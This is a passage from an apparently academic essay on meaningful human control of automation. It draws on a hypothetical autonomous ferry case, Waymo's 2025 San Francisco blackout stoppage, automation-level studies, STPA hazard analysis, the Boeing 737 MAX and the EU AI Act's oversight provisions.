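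Suppose each ferry runs for nine minutes between alarms and the operator needs 60 seconds to deal with each alarm. The formula gives (540 + 60) / 60 = 10 ferries. Three ferries would take up only 30% of the operator's time, so the company might conclude that it had more than enough staff.

But the formula works only if the ferries need help one at a time. Suppose the company has halved their speed near kayaks, which gives the operator about 140 seconds to respond to each alarm. If all three alarms sound together, the operator finishes with the first ferry after 60 seconds, the second after 120 and the third after 180. By then the third ferry has hit a kayak, even though the operator made no mistake and has little to do for most of the day.

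Alarms will overlap fairly often even if they are unrelated. Each ferry needs attention for a tenth of the time, so when one alarm sounds, there is about a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) that the operator is already busy with at least one of the other two ferries. Fog, low sun or a failed data link can affect all three at once and make overlaps far more likely. A company should therefore base its staffing on how many ferries could need help at once and how long the last one can wait. The formula is still useful for ruling out arrangements that would overload the operator even if the alarms were perfectly spaced.

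### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars drive themselves and contact remote staff when they are unsure how to proceed. Waymo (2026) reported that it had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per person. Assuming a typical request takes 30 seconds, the formula would allow this ratio if each car ran for at least 21 minutes between requests. The staff give advice but do not steer, and only a team in the United States can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

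On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff and waited for an answer before crossing. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a sudden rise in requests created a backlog and that the delays added to congestion.

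Waymo (2026) later gave the state regulator a timeline. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests to staff rose well above their usual level and took longer to answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

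The city's account shows why the delays mattered. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, and at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes. (The authority also writes that over 1,500 cars stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, not cars.) Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency personnel once waited 53 minutes to get through. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor eventually phoned the company's chief executive and asked him to take the cars off the road.

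Some cars blocked each other. Stanford CIS notes that staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult when staff handle each car separately. Safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. With a large fleet, they left cars standing in the road waiting for a person to respond. Staff answering individual requests had very little time, but in the several hours between the first dark traffic signals and the surge, a manager could have changed the rule for every car or withdrawn the fleet.

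Waymo has since made this kind of decision easier. An internal system alerts it when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests for help. One decision about a region can replace many about single junctions. This moves the cars towards prior control, although someone still has to notice the blackout and act on the day. Most of the figures come from Waymo. It refused to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car on the road, so outsiders cannot judge how large a surge it could handle now.

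### Handing back one decision at a time

A self-driving car that waits at a junction for advice stops doing its job while it waits. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, proposes a design for air traffic control in which the automation keeps working while it consults a person. The automation hands back a single decision instead of the whole task, which avoids the sudden takeovers that Bainbridge warned about.

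In their example, two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The automation's best solution is to turn one of them slightly to the right, but this would take it 1.7 nautical miles closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow. A left turn is also safe but makes the flight longer. Only the human controller can ask the neighbouring controller for an exception, so the consultation has four steps:

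1. The automation identifies that it needs the controller's help.
2. It works out whether to ask, when to ask and how to put the question.
3. The controller considers the question and answers.
4. The automation carries out the right turn if the answer is yes, and the left turn if it is no.

Nylin and colleagues use the levels of the Joint Control Framework to choose how the automation presents a decision to the controller. The controller decides whether an aircraft may fly closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow, which suits someone who is working on goals and trade-offs. Choosing between a left and a right turn would require the controller to study the positions of the two aircraft involved.

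The timing depends on the latest moment an answer would still be useful. The automation must prompt the controller early enough to leave a fixed minimum time for thinking, but no earlier than a limit the controller can adjust. Between those two points it tries to detect a quiet moment, for example by tracking the controller's eyes. If it finds none, or if the controller does not reply, it turns the aircraft left, and the only drawback is some extra flying.

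A ferry could slow down as soon as it detected an unknown object, ask the operator whether to go round it, and stop well short if no answer came. This harmless fallback is the best part of the design. Waymo's cars had no equivalent, because a car that got no answer stayed where it was.

However, Nylin and colleagues intend the design only for non-critical situations, and they demonstrated it with a scripted simulation instead of testing it with controllers. The design also depends on the automation detecting situations it can't handle. If a classifier mistakes a kayak for a reflection, nothing prompts the system to consult anyone, so the ferry would need another safeguard against that error.

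### When prior control is enough

Prior control can replace intervention if four conditions hold:

- People can foresee the situations that matter for as long as their instructions apply. This is easier for a ten-minute crossing than for a month of service.
- Whoever gives the instructions knows from tests how the machine will carry them out.
- The machine has a safe response to situations that the instructions do not cover, and this response does not depend on a reply. Stopping is not always safe, as the delayed ambulance in San Francisco shows.
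- Someone sees the results and can change the instructions before the next similar event.

An automatic stop for kayaks could meet all four conditions if the sensors detect kayaks reliably and the ferry can hold its position without blocking other vessels. The operator would add little in the last 50 seconds, so it would be unreasonable to require that a person be able to prevent every collision by hand. A diver's flag or a boat on fire does not meet the first condition unless someone has planned for it. If no one has, the ferry needs a person who can interpret the scene and an automatic way to keep everyone safe until that person does.

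Johnsen and Park are therefore right to want people who can intervene, but those people do not always have to act within seconds. For a fast and familiar danger, it may be enough that someone can change the rule afterwards. When the danger is unfamiliar, someone has to be available while it lasts.

### An experiment on live intervention

The San Francisco case and the driving studies don't show how much a live operator adds once a ferry can stop itself. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning operators to three simulated arrangements. In the first, only the operator can stop a ferry. In the second, the ferries stop themselves within limits the operator set before the shift, and the operator cannot intervene. In the third, the ferries stop themselves and the operator can also intervene.

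Each operator would supervise three ferries for several hours, since attention may fail after long quiet periods. People who had not helped design the ferries would write the surprise events, which should include fog that affects all three at once. The researchers would count collisions, near misses and harmful interventions, and compare the two arrangements with automatic stopping. If operators who could intervene prevented more harm than they caused, the company would have a good reason to keep them on watch. If they made no difference, the company might do better to spend the money on sensors and people who review the rules.

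The experiment would need many trials because serious failures are rare. To be 95% confident that an arrangement fails in fewer than 1 in 100 surprises, researchers would need about 300 independent trials without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A passenger service would need a much lower failure rate, so the simulator could show which arrangement works better but not that any of them is safe enough.

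## Does more involvement give people more control?

A company that keeps ferry operators on watch has to decide how much work to leave them. Giving them more to do does not necessarily give them more control. An operator who confirms every small course correction may be busy and feel in charge without changing the ferry's route. Experiments have separately measured how much people do, how much control they feel and how much they change what happens, and found that these do not always increase together.

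### Automation that helps until it fails

In an experiment published in 1995, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which then failed. After the failure, those with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept over the task. The researchers attributed the loss to people passively receiving information instead of actively working through it.

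Later studies compared several degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the automation does more of a step or also does later steps. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* uses alarms as an example. An alarm that identifies the problem is more automated than one that only signals that something is wrong, and an alarm that also recommends a response is more automated still.

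Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such studies. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while it functioned, but they lost situation awareness and did worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

Performance tended to rise with the degree of automation in routine operation (average rank correlation 0.51) and to fall with it after a failure (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger in studies that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses the action (0.68 and −0.90), but there were only six of these studies, and not all measured recovery. The researchers ranked conditions by whether the original studies had found significant differences, so the correlations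 do not show how large the losses were.

Even if the effect is real, less automation is not always safer. Suppose that with little automation, a ferry operator makes a dangerous mistake on 10 of every 10,000 ordinary crossings and fails to recover from 20% of software failures. With more automation, mistakes fall to 2 in 10,000, but the operator fails to recover from 60% of software failures. The extra automation prevents 8 dangerous events per 10,000 crossings but adds an average of 0.4 for each software failure. Passengers are therefore safer with more automation if the software fails on fewer than 20 crossings in 10,000, even though the operator is worse at taking over.

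Whether more involvement helps also depends on which part of the task people keep. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload (1999)*, people recovered less well from failures when the automation had been carrying out the actions for them. But they performed worse when they worked out the options jointly with the computer than when either did it alone, and they were more aware of the situation when the computer chose between the options.

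### Why nuclear operators did not show the same pattern

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used participants who were not students. Those four studies give little support for the trade-off.

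Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalyze four nuclear simulator studies. In one from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched test scores, video and interviews for moments when the crew had lost track of the process. They flagged 17 probable cases but concluded, after experts had examined them, that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

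Two experiments from 2002 varied how much of a written procedure the computer carried out. In one, more automation made routine work more efficient (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014) but had no effect on workload, awareness or how people dealt with failures. Most participants were engineers who worked alone, so it is weak evidence about licensed crews. In the other, which used licensed operators and four degrees of automation, response times and task performance did not get worse with more automation, and awareness scores improved (F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05). In 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning published a test of the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full nuclear simulator, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*.

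In their reply to that paper, Wickens and colleagues argue that it did not test the lumberjack effect properly. The simulated fault was a valve that failed to close, while the computerised procedures kept working. Those procedures are a tool for handling faults, so it would be unsurprising if they helped people handle one. A proper test would have made the procedures themselves stop working or give wrong advice. The paper also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during failures.

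They also criticise the awareness measure, which relied on operators' judgements of how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators' own ratings of how far they had fallen out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a real difference.

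I think the objection about what failed best explains the conflict, because it means the two sides were partly studying different events.

A ferry operator could face either kind of failure. If a thruster fails while the software gives sound advice, more automation may help. If the classifier misses a kayak, the automation itself has failed, and the lumberjack effect is more likely to apply. Professional training may also matter, since a licensed operator understands the plant and a student with a few hours' practice does not, but no study on either side has compared the two groups on the same task.

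"More automation" may also be too vague to predict much in a real plant. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm experts' classification of six realistic scenarios from a 1998 study as high or low in automation. They counted which automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often people took over from them by hand. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. At a drilling workshop in 2014, a software architect asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody did. Research on partly automated cars is mixed too. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

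### Which flying skills fade

Bainbridge expected people who supervise automation to lose both their physical skills and their knowledge of the process. Casner and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots used, graded their flying and asked them what they were thinking about.

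The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

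The experiment did not follow pilots over the years, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost. But it suggests that a ferry operator would need more than a short spell of hand-steering in every shift. With the usual aids switched off, the operator should also practise judging where a ferry will stop or working out which sensor is wrong.

### How much control people feel

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing something through one's own actions. People tend to perceive the time between a deliberate action and its effect as shorter than it is, so researchers can measure the feeling indirectly by asking people to estimate that time. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used this method with 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory who had no particular expertise in flying.

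Participants watched an aircraft on a screen and had to change its heading when another aircraft got in the way. The computer always detected the conflict, but the rest of the work varied:

| Automation | Chooses the heading | Enters it with a wheel | Presses the button to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
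| Highest | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated this delay in nine trials at each degree of automation, then rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. Their estimates grew longer with every increase in automation (F(3,36) = 26.15, p < 0.01), and their ratings fell (F(3,36) = 46.20, p < 0.01). At the shortest delay, the estimates did not differ significantly between degrees of automation, so they work as a measure only in some conditions.

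In the two middle rows, the computer chose the heading and the person pressed the button. People felt more responsible for the manoeuvre when they also turned the wheel, although this gave them no part in choosing it. A company could therefore make operators feel more in control by giving them more to do by hand, without giving them any more influence.

Berberian and colleagues left open whether people who feel more in control also perform better.

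### When driver and automation share the wheel

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured both what drivers felt and how they behaved when using two ways of steering a partly automated car in a simulator. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel, so the driver can feel where the automation is steering and correct it continuously. In traded control, either the driver or the automation steers. The automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than a small force, and gradually resumed once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

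The 24 drivers, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. They overtook slower vehicles on a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 kilometres per hour, with no control over the pedals. Each drove once manually and four times in each automated mode. During every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit them if the driver had not intervened. After each drive, participants rated their experience from 1 to 10.

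The table gives differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the results varied.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Number of interventions | 1.37 SD more |
| Reaction time when the automation failed | 1.33 SD shorter |
| Greatest force on the wheel | 0.57 SD lower |
| Rating of "sufficient control" | Higher |
| Distance from the automation's planned path | No clear difference |
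| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 SD longer |

Drivers with shared control did more, felt more in control and kept a larger safety margin, although there was no clear difference in how far they changed the car's path overall. This suggests that the timing of their actions made the difference. But the researchers used different signals to detect reactions and interventions in the two modes, so part of the difference may come from the measurement.

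Across individual drives, slower reactions went with higher ratings of control (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. Drivers who felt in control may have become complacent. The researchers doubt this because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings. However, their statistical model accounted for steering mode, so confident drivers could still have been slower within each mode. They also suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may make drivers more aware of their own influence.

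The result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour, and a strict correction for that many tests would require p to be below about 0.003. Only one link meets that threshold. Drivers felt that the car understood them better when they and the automation pushed against each other less (β = −0.34, p = 0.001), even though the car followed a recorded path and never adapted to them.

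Drivers also felt highly responsible in both modes. The researchers had told them to intervene when the car behaved unsafely, and that seems to have been enough for them to accept responsibility, whether or not the steering system helped them fulfill it. A company should therefore not treat an operator's acceptance of responsibility as evidence that they can fulfill it.

Shared control looks promising in the experiment, but about 14 minutes of driving is too little to show what happens after weeks of routine use. The experiment also tested only failures in which the person could do better than the automation. Where the automation is better, as it may be at emergency braking, a driver who continuously corrects it could make things worse.

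### Why good results do not prove control

A ferry may avoid every kayak because its operator is capable or because few kayaks came near it, so its record alone doesn't show whether the operator is capable. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, discussed this problem with five experts on meaningful human control. They considered a robot that searches burning buildings, makes routine decisions itself and hands morally sensitive ones to a person, such as whether to send firefighters into danger to rescue a victim. The operator can also step in when the robot wrongly treats a sensitive decision as routine.

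The experts regarded control as a matter of degree and warned against inferring it from a single good outcome, since a robot without adequate control can perform well by chance. An operator in control can also make a mistake. Results over many situations are better evidence, but researchers still need to find out why an operator failed to step in. All five experts thought control was lacking when the operator was overloaded. If an operator had not realised that a decision was sensitive, they thought it mattered whether the operator could have known. Several added that the person with control might be the robot's designer.

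Two of the experts considered it important for operators to have a high hit rate, the share of necessary interventions that they make. They were less concerned about unnecessary interventions. But an operator can get a perfect hit rate by taking over everything. Suppose the robot keeps 100 decisions for itself and should have handed over 10 of them. One operator steps in 15 times and catches 9 of the 10. Another takes over all 100 and catches all 10, but does the robot's whole job and would soon be overloaded in a real fire. Researchers should therefore report unnecessary interventions as well.

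Verhagen and colleagues propose an evaluation based on the scoring method that Calvert and colleagues developed for the tracing condition. It scores a person's involvement, their ability to understand and use the system, and their understanding of their moral responsibility. A low score at one stage limits the scores that follow. An operator who scores 3 for involvement and 0 for ability ends with 0, because involvement cannot make up for an inability to act. Their proposal comes from one discussion among five experts, and they have not yet tried it with operators.

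### What this means for the accounts of control

The lumberjack effect and the evidence from the pilots give some support to Johnsen and Park's demand that people stay engaged, but only if engagement includes thinking about the process. Confirming the software's choices all day would not be enough. The evidence also fits Grote's preference for complete tasks, which require people to plan and check their work, better than it fits a rule that people should do as much as possible by hand.

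Rasmussen and Vicente's approach offers a way to keep people thinking while automation does more. According to slides hosted by NASA, making automation transparent can reduce the harm when it fails. The meta-analysis found no clear sign that better displays had this effect, but it included too few studies to rule the effect out.

The results are less useful for deciding whether people need to be involved at all. Hollnagel and Woods could accept an operator who has become worse at taking over if the joint system keeps ferries safer overall. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could attribute control to a designer. For them, the main lesson of the driving experiment is that people's reports of feeling responsible don't show that they understand the system well enough to meet the tracing condition.

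### An experiment that separates doing from deciding

Researchers could test what kind of involvement matters by randomly assigning professional ferry operators to approve each manoeuvre the software chose, enter the software's choice by hand, or compare several manoeuvres and choose one. Approving and entering differ only in physical work, while choosing also requires judgement.

After several weeks of simulated shifts, each operator would face only one surprise, because a first would make them more alert to a second. For half of each group, the software would silently miss a kayak. For the other half, a thruster would fail while the software kept giving good advice. This would test both kinds of failure in the dispute over the lumberjack effect.

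The researchers would record what operators did and how much control they felt they had. They would then replay each event in the simulator without the operator's commands to measure what effect those commands had. If the ferry still stopped safely, the operator's actions had not been needed.

The researchers would need about 80 operators for each combination of job and failure, or 480 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in successful recoveries from 60% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 40% to 80% would take only about 120 operators in all. Several companies would probably have to take part.

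If only the operators who chose manoeuvres recovered better, companies should leave decisions to people but need not give them extra manual work. If the operators who entered manoeuvres felt more in control than those who approved them but recovered no better, companies should stop treating that feeling as evidence of control. If the jobs made a difference only when the software failed, both sides of the nuclear dispute would have been right about the failures they studied.

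## Does control lie with the operator or with the organisation?

Even when an operator chooses every manoeuvre, other people have chosen the display, the software version and the number of ferries. Accounts of control disagree about how much this matters. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe control at the console, and most studies of takeovers measure it there too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also look for control among designers, managers and lawmakers. Johnsen and Park take a middle position: they want the operator to be able to intervene, but expect the company to make that possible.

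The disagreement affects what a company does after an accident. If control lies with the operator, the ferry company should retrain the operator or redesign the screen. If it lies with the organisation, the company should first ask who decided that one person could watch three ferries, and on what evidence.

### Limits that people enforce at every level

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes the case for looking beyond the operator at the console. Engineers traditionally study safety by dividing a system into parts, estimating how often each part fails and combining the results. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that this method misses accidents in which every part works as specified.

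One example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in its legs were supposed to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, so the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. This sensor behaviour was expected, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements. A less serious failure stopped a car ferry service in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the service could not resume until enough tow trucks arrived.

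In Leveson's accident model, safety depends on how a system's parts interact, and people maintain safety by enforcing constraints on what the system may do. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. If each airline chose its own best schedule, they might all try to land at the same busy hour, so air traffic controllers enforce the limit for all of them. Regulators set limits for the airlines and the controllers. An accident means that someone or something in this hierarchy failed to enforce a constraint, or that nobody had set one.

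Every controller in the hierarchy needs a goal, a means of acting, a model of the process, and feedback to keep that model accurate. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) draws the lander's software as such a controller. The engines shut off as commanded, but false feedback had made the software's model wrong, so before landing it gave a command that would have been correct on the ground.

Managers and regulators need the same four things, so the model supports the organisational view. A manager who assigns three ferries to each operator relies on a model of how fast operators work. If nobody tells the manager how long the work takes, that model can stay wrong for years, and operators cannot correct it by being more careful.

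### A hazard analysis of the ferries

Leveson's method for finding such faults before an accident is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists its four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions and identify loss scenarios.

The analyst begins by identifying the losses to prevent and the hazards. VTT, a Finnish research centre, describes a hazard as a state that comes before a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. For the ferry company, the loss is an injury or death on the water. The hazard is a ferry moving towards someone who is already within its stopping distance. The constraint is therefore that a ferry must always be able to stop before it reaches anyone in its path.

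Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which records who controls what and what they learn in return:

| Controller | Means of acting | What its model must get right | Feedback in the ferry case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry software | Steering and alarms | Where the obstacles are | Sensor readings, sorted by the changed classifier |
| Operator | Approving the route, pressing stop | How early the alarm sounds and where the ferry can stop | Positions and alarms, but no stopping distances and no news of the change |
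| Company managers | Staffing, displays, speed limits, accepting software | How early the classifier detects kayaks and how long operators need | The supplier's notice, but no measured response times |
| Supplier | Changing the classifier | How the company uses it | Whatever the company reports |
| Regulator | Permits and conditions | Whether the service still runs as approved | Whatever the company reports |

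In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks how it could lead to the hazard. STPA uses four standard possibilities. They apply to a manager's decision as well as to an operator's button:

| How the command could be unsafe | Operator: stop the ferry | Managers: put a new classifier into service |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The operator does not stop for a kayak | They keep an old version with a known fault |
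| Someone gives it when it does harm | The ferry stops in the path of a larger ship | They accept a version that detects kayaks later |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator presses stop when the kayak is already within the stopping distance | They start using it before they brief the operators |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The operator cancels the stop while the kayak is still ahead | They end the trial before testing it in low sun |

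The last step is to explain why a competent person might do one of these things. Suppose the old classifier recognised kayaks at 330 metres. At 3 metres per second, its alarm sounded 110 seconds before impact and left a time budget of 70 seconds, so an operator who took 60 seconds could stop the ferry. The new classifier recognises kayaks at 270 metres, which cuts the budget to 50 seconds. The operator in the ferry case took the same 60 seconds that had always been enough before, and so acted ten seconds too late.

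The operator's model of the ferry was out of date because there was no feedback path from the classifier to the operator, and the company did not pass on the supplier's notice. There was also no feedback path from operators to managers, who did not know how long operators took. A manager who knew both that time and the reduced detection distance could have cut the ferries' speed in proportion to the drop in detection distance, to about 2.45 metres per second. The alarm would again have sounded 110 seconds before impact, leaving the operator at least 70 seconds to respond.

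The right scenario is easier to find when the analyst already knows about the collision. Without that knowledge, an analyst might have listed dozens of scenarios and paid no special attention to the supplier's notice. Leveson and Thomas report that, in many comparisons, STPA found every cause that older methods found, plus others, in less time and at lower cost. In some cases, it was also the only method that found the cause of a real accident the analysts did not know about. Those blind comparisons are the most persuasive evidence, but the claim comes from the method's developers, who cite presentations at their own workshops. Finding more possible causes also does not necessarily reduce accidents.

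### Mapping a system that does not exist yet

STPA works best when there is already a design to diagram. Rasmussen's framework for managing risk is looser, and people can use it earlier. Brady and Naikar (2022) explain in *Development of Rasmussen's risk management framework for analysing multi-level sociotechnical influences* that he developed it in 1997 because industries had become so closely connected that local causes no longer explained their accidents. Decisions at several levels of society, from government down to the hazardous work itself, contribute to these accidents.

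Rasmussen and his colleague Svedung turned this idea into four maps. The first shows the decisions and conditions behind one accident, and the second combines several accidents of the same type. The third shows the people and organisations whose ordinary work could affect such accidents, and the fourth shows what information passes between them. On the fourth map, the ferry company's problem would appear as a missing line between whoever received the supplier's notice and the shore centre. The maps are meant to let each decision-maker see the dangerous side effects of their choices in time to adapt, but analysts have mostly used the first map, to explain accidents that have already happened.

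Brady and Naikar adapt the framework for planning. Their map has six levels (societal, governmental, regulatory, organisational, human and technological) and links factors at each level to four outcomes: safety, productivity, health and acceptability. It also separates links based on observation from those that are based on argument or are only hypotheses. They tried it on a hypothetical future workforce of people and AI agents in the Royal Australian Air Force, using factors from published research. A ferry company could draw a similar map before buying any software, linking, for example, public trust to the regulator's conditions, and those conditions to the number of ferries per operator.

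They also criticise a method that Leveson helped to develop for early designs, because it seems to assume that designers can specify the goals and control actions in advance. This concern is fair for anyone who, like Rasmussen, worries most about unforeseen events. But their own map is a proof of concept, and they have not shown that it leads to better designs. A company can use it to find factors it has overlooked, but not to calculate whether 50 seconds is enough.

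### How far from the console can control reach?

If managers and regulators count as controllers, the definition of control needs a limit, or it would include everyone who ever influenced a ferry. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) defines control as enough influence to keep a situation in a state that the controller prefers, so someone with less influence than that does not have control.

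Flemisch and colleagues place this idea in a bow-tie diagram, a tool the chemical industry developed to analyse accidents. The critical event is the knot in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences, and the measures to limit them, on the right. They then draw larger layers around the people and machine at the centre: connected systems, organisations, societies and the planet. In the ferry case, the knot is the moment when the kayak comes within the stopping distance. The classifier change and the staffing decision are on the left, in the organisation layer. The rescue of the kayaker is on the right, followed by the investigation and any new rules.

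The diagram includes direct control, with feedback in the present, and indirect control, also called prior control. Direct control can also be remote. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of a president in the White House Situation Room who watches a raid live and can abort it. Indirect control becomes less reliable as time passes and the system grows more complex, and they expect most people will at some point stop calling it control.

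The organisational view has a serious limit. A manager who chose the staffing last month influenced the collision, but controlled the risk only if they could reasonably predict what would follow and correct it. The bow tie does not show how to calculate the threshold between influence and control, so an investigator still has to argue about where it lies.

### The 737 MAX: decisions made above the cockpit

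Dekker and Woods used the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes to show the danger of strong, silent automation. The official reports also show that people far from the cockpit had removed much of the pilots' control before either aircraft took off.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added the MCAS software to make the plane handle like its predecessors. In the original design, each activation could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised this limit to 2.5 degrees so that the software would also work at low speeds.

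In a 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, the NTSB examined the assumptions about pilots in Boeing's safety assessment. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail, pull against it and correct it. Boeing tested this in a simulator by producing the movement without simulating the false sensor reading that could cause it. In the accidents, the false reading also set off a continuous stall warning and other alerts, so the pilots had to work out which of several apparent problems was the dangerous one.

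The transport committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Like the ferry company, Boeing relied on operators to respond faster than the evidence would have supported, but the ferry company had never measured its operators' response times.

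The pilots never lacked a goal. Decisions by Boeing and the FAA took away much of what else a controller needs:

| What the pilots needed | Decision that weakened it |
|---|---|
| A model of the process | Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA staff who agreed did not know how far Boeing had extended it. |
| Feedback | An alert for disagreeing sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and postponed the correction until 2020. |
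| A means of acting | Boeing allowed MCAS to activate repeatedly, so pilots had to keep undoing its commands. |

Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the software hidden. According to the House committee, it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

Information also got lost inside an airline. Indonesia's accident investigators found in 2019 that another Lion Air crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the evening before the first crash. That crew switched off the electric trim and landed safely, but their log entry did not mention the continuous stall warning or the procedure they had used, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned of them. After the crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if the software was not corrected. It let the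 fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and the second crash followed within months.

The first crew's safe landing shows that pilots still had some control. The NTSB objected that Ethiopia's final report on the second crash included too little about the crew's performance, and argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. That may be right, but it only weakly supports the design, which relied on crews performing a difficult task correctly during several simultaneous warnings.

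The FAA allowed the Boeing 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the MCAS flight-control software to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and activate only once per event. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator. These changes gave control back to the pilots, but the pilots could not have made any of them themselves, which suggests that control had lain with the organisations.

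### What the EU's AI Act asks, and of whom

European law also makes organisations responsible for giving operators control of "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, resist relying on it too much and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and bring the system to a safe stop. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

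The duties in both articles fall on companies and are supposed to benefit the person at the console. But Article 14 sets no minimum time, so a company could still argue that 50 seconds was adequate.

The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems through Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to work out how companies can comply.

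Even then, Article 14 may not bind the ferry company directly. For marine equipment, as for cars, trains and aircraft, the Act works through existing safety rules. EU lawmakers have to take Article 14 into account when they revise those rules. Maritime law will therefore largely determine what the ferry operator can demand.

### What the code for autonomous ships adds

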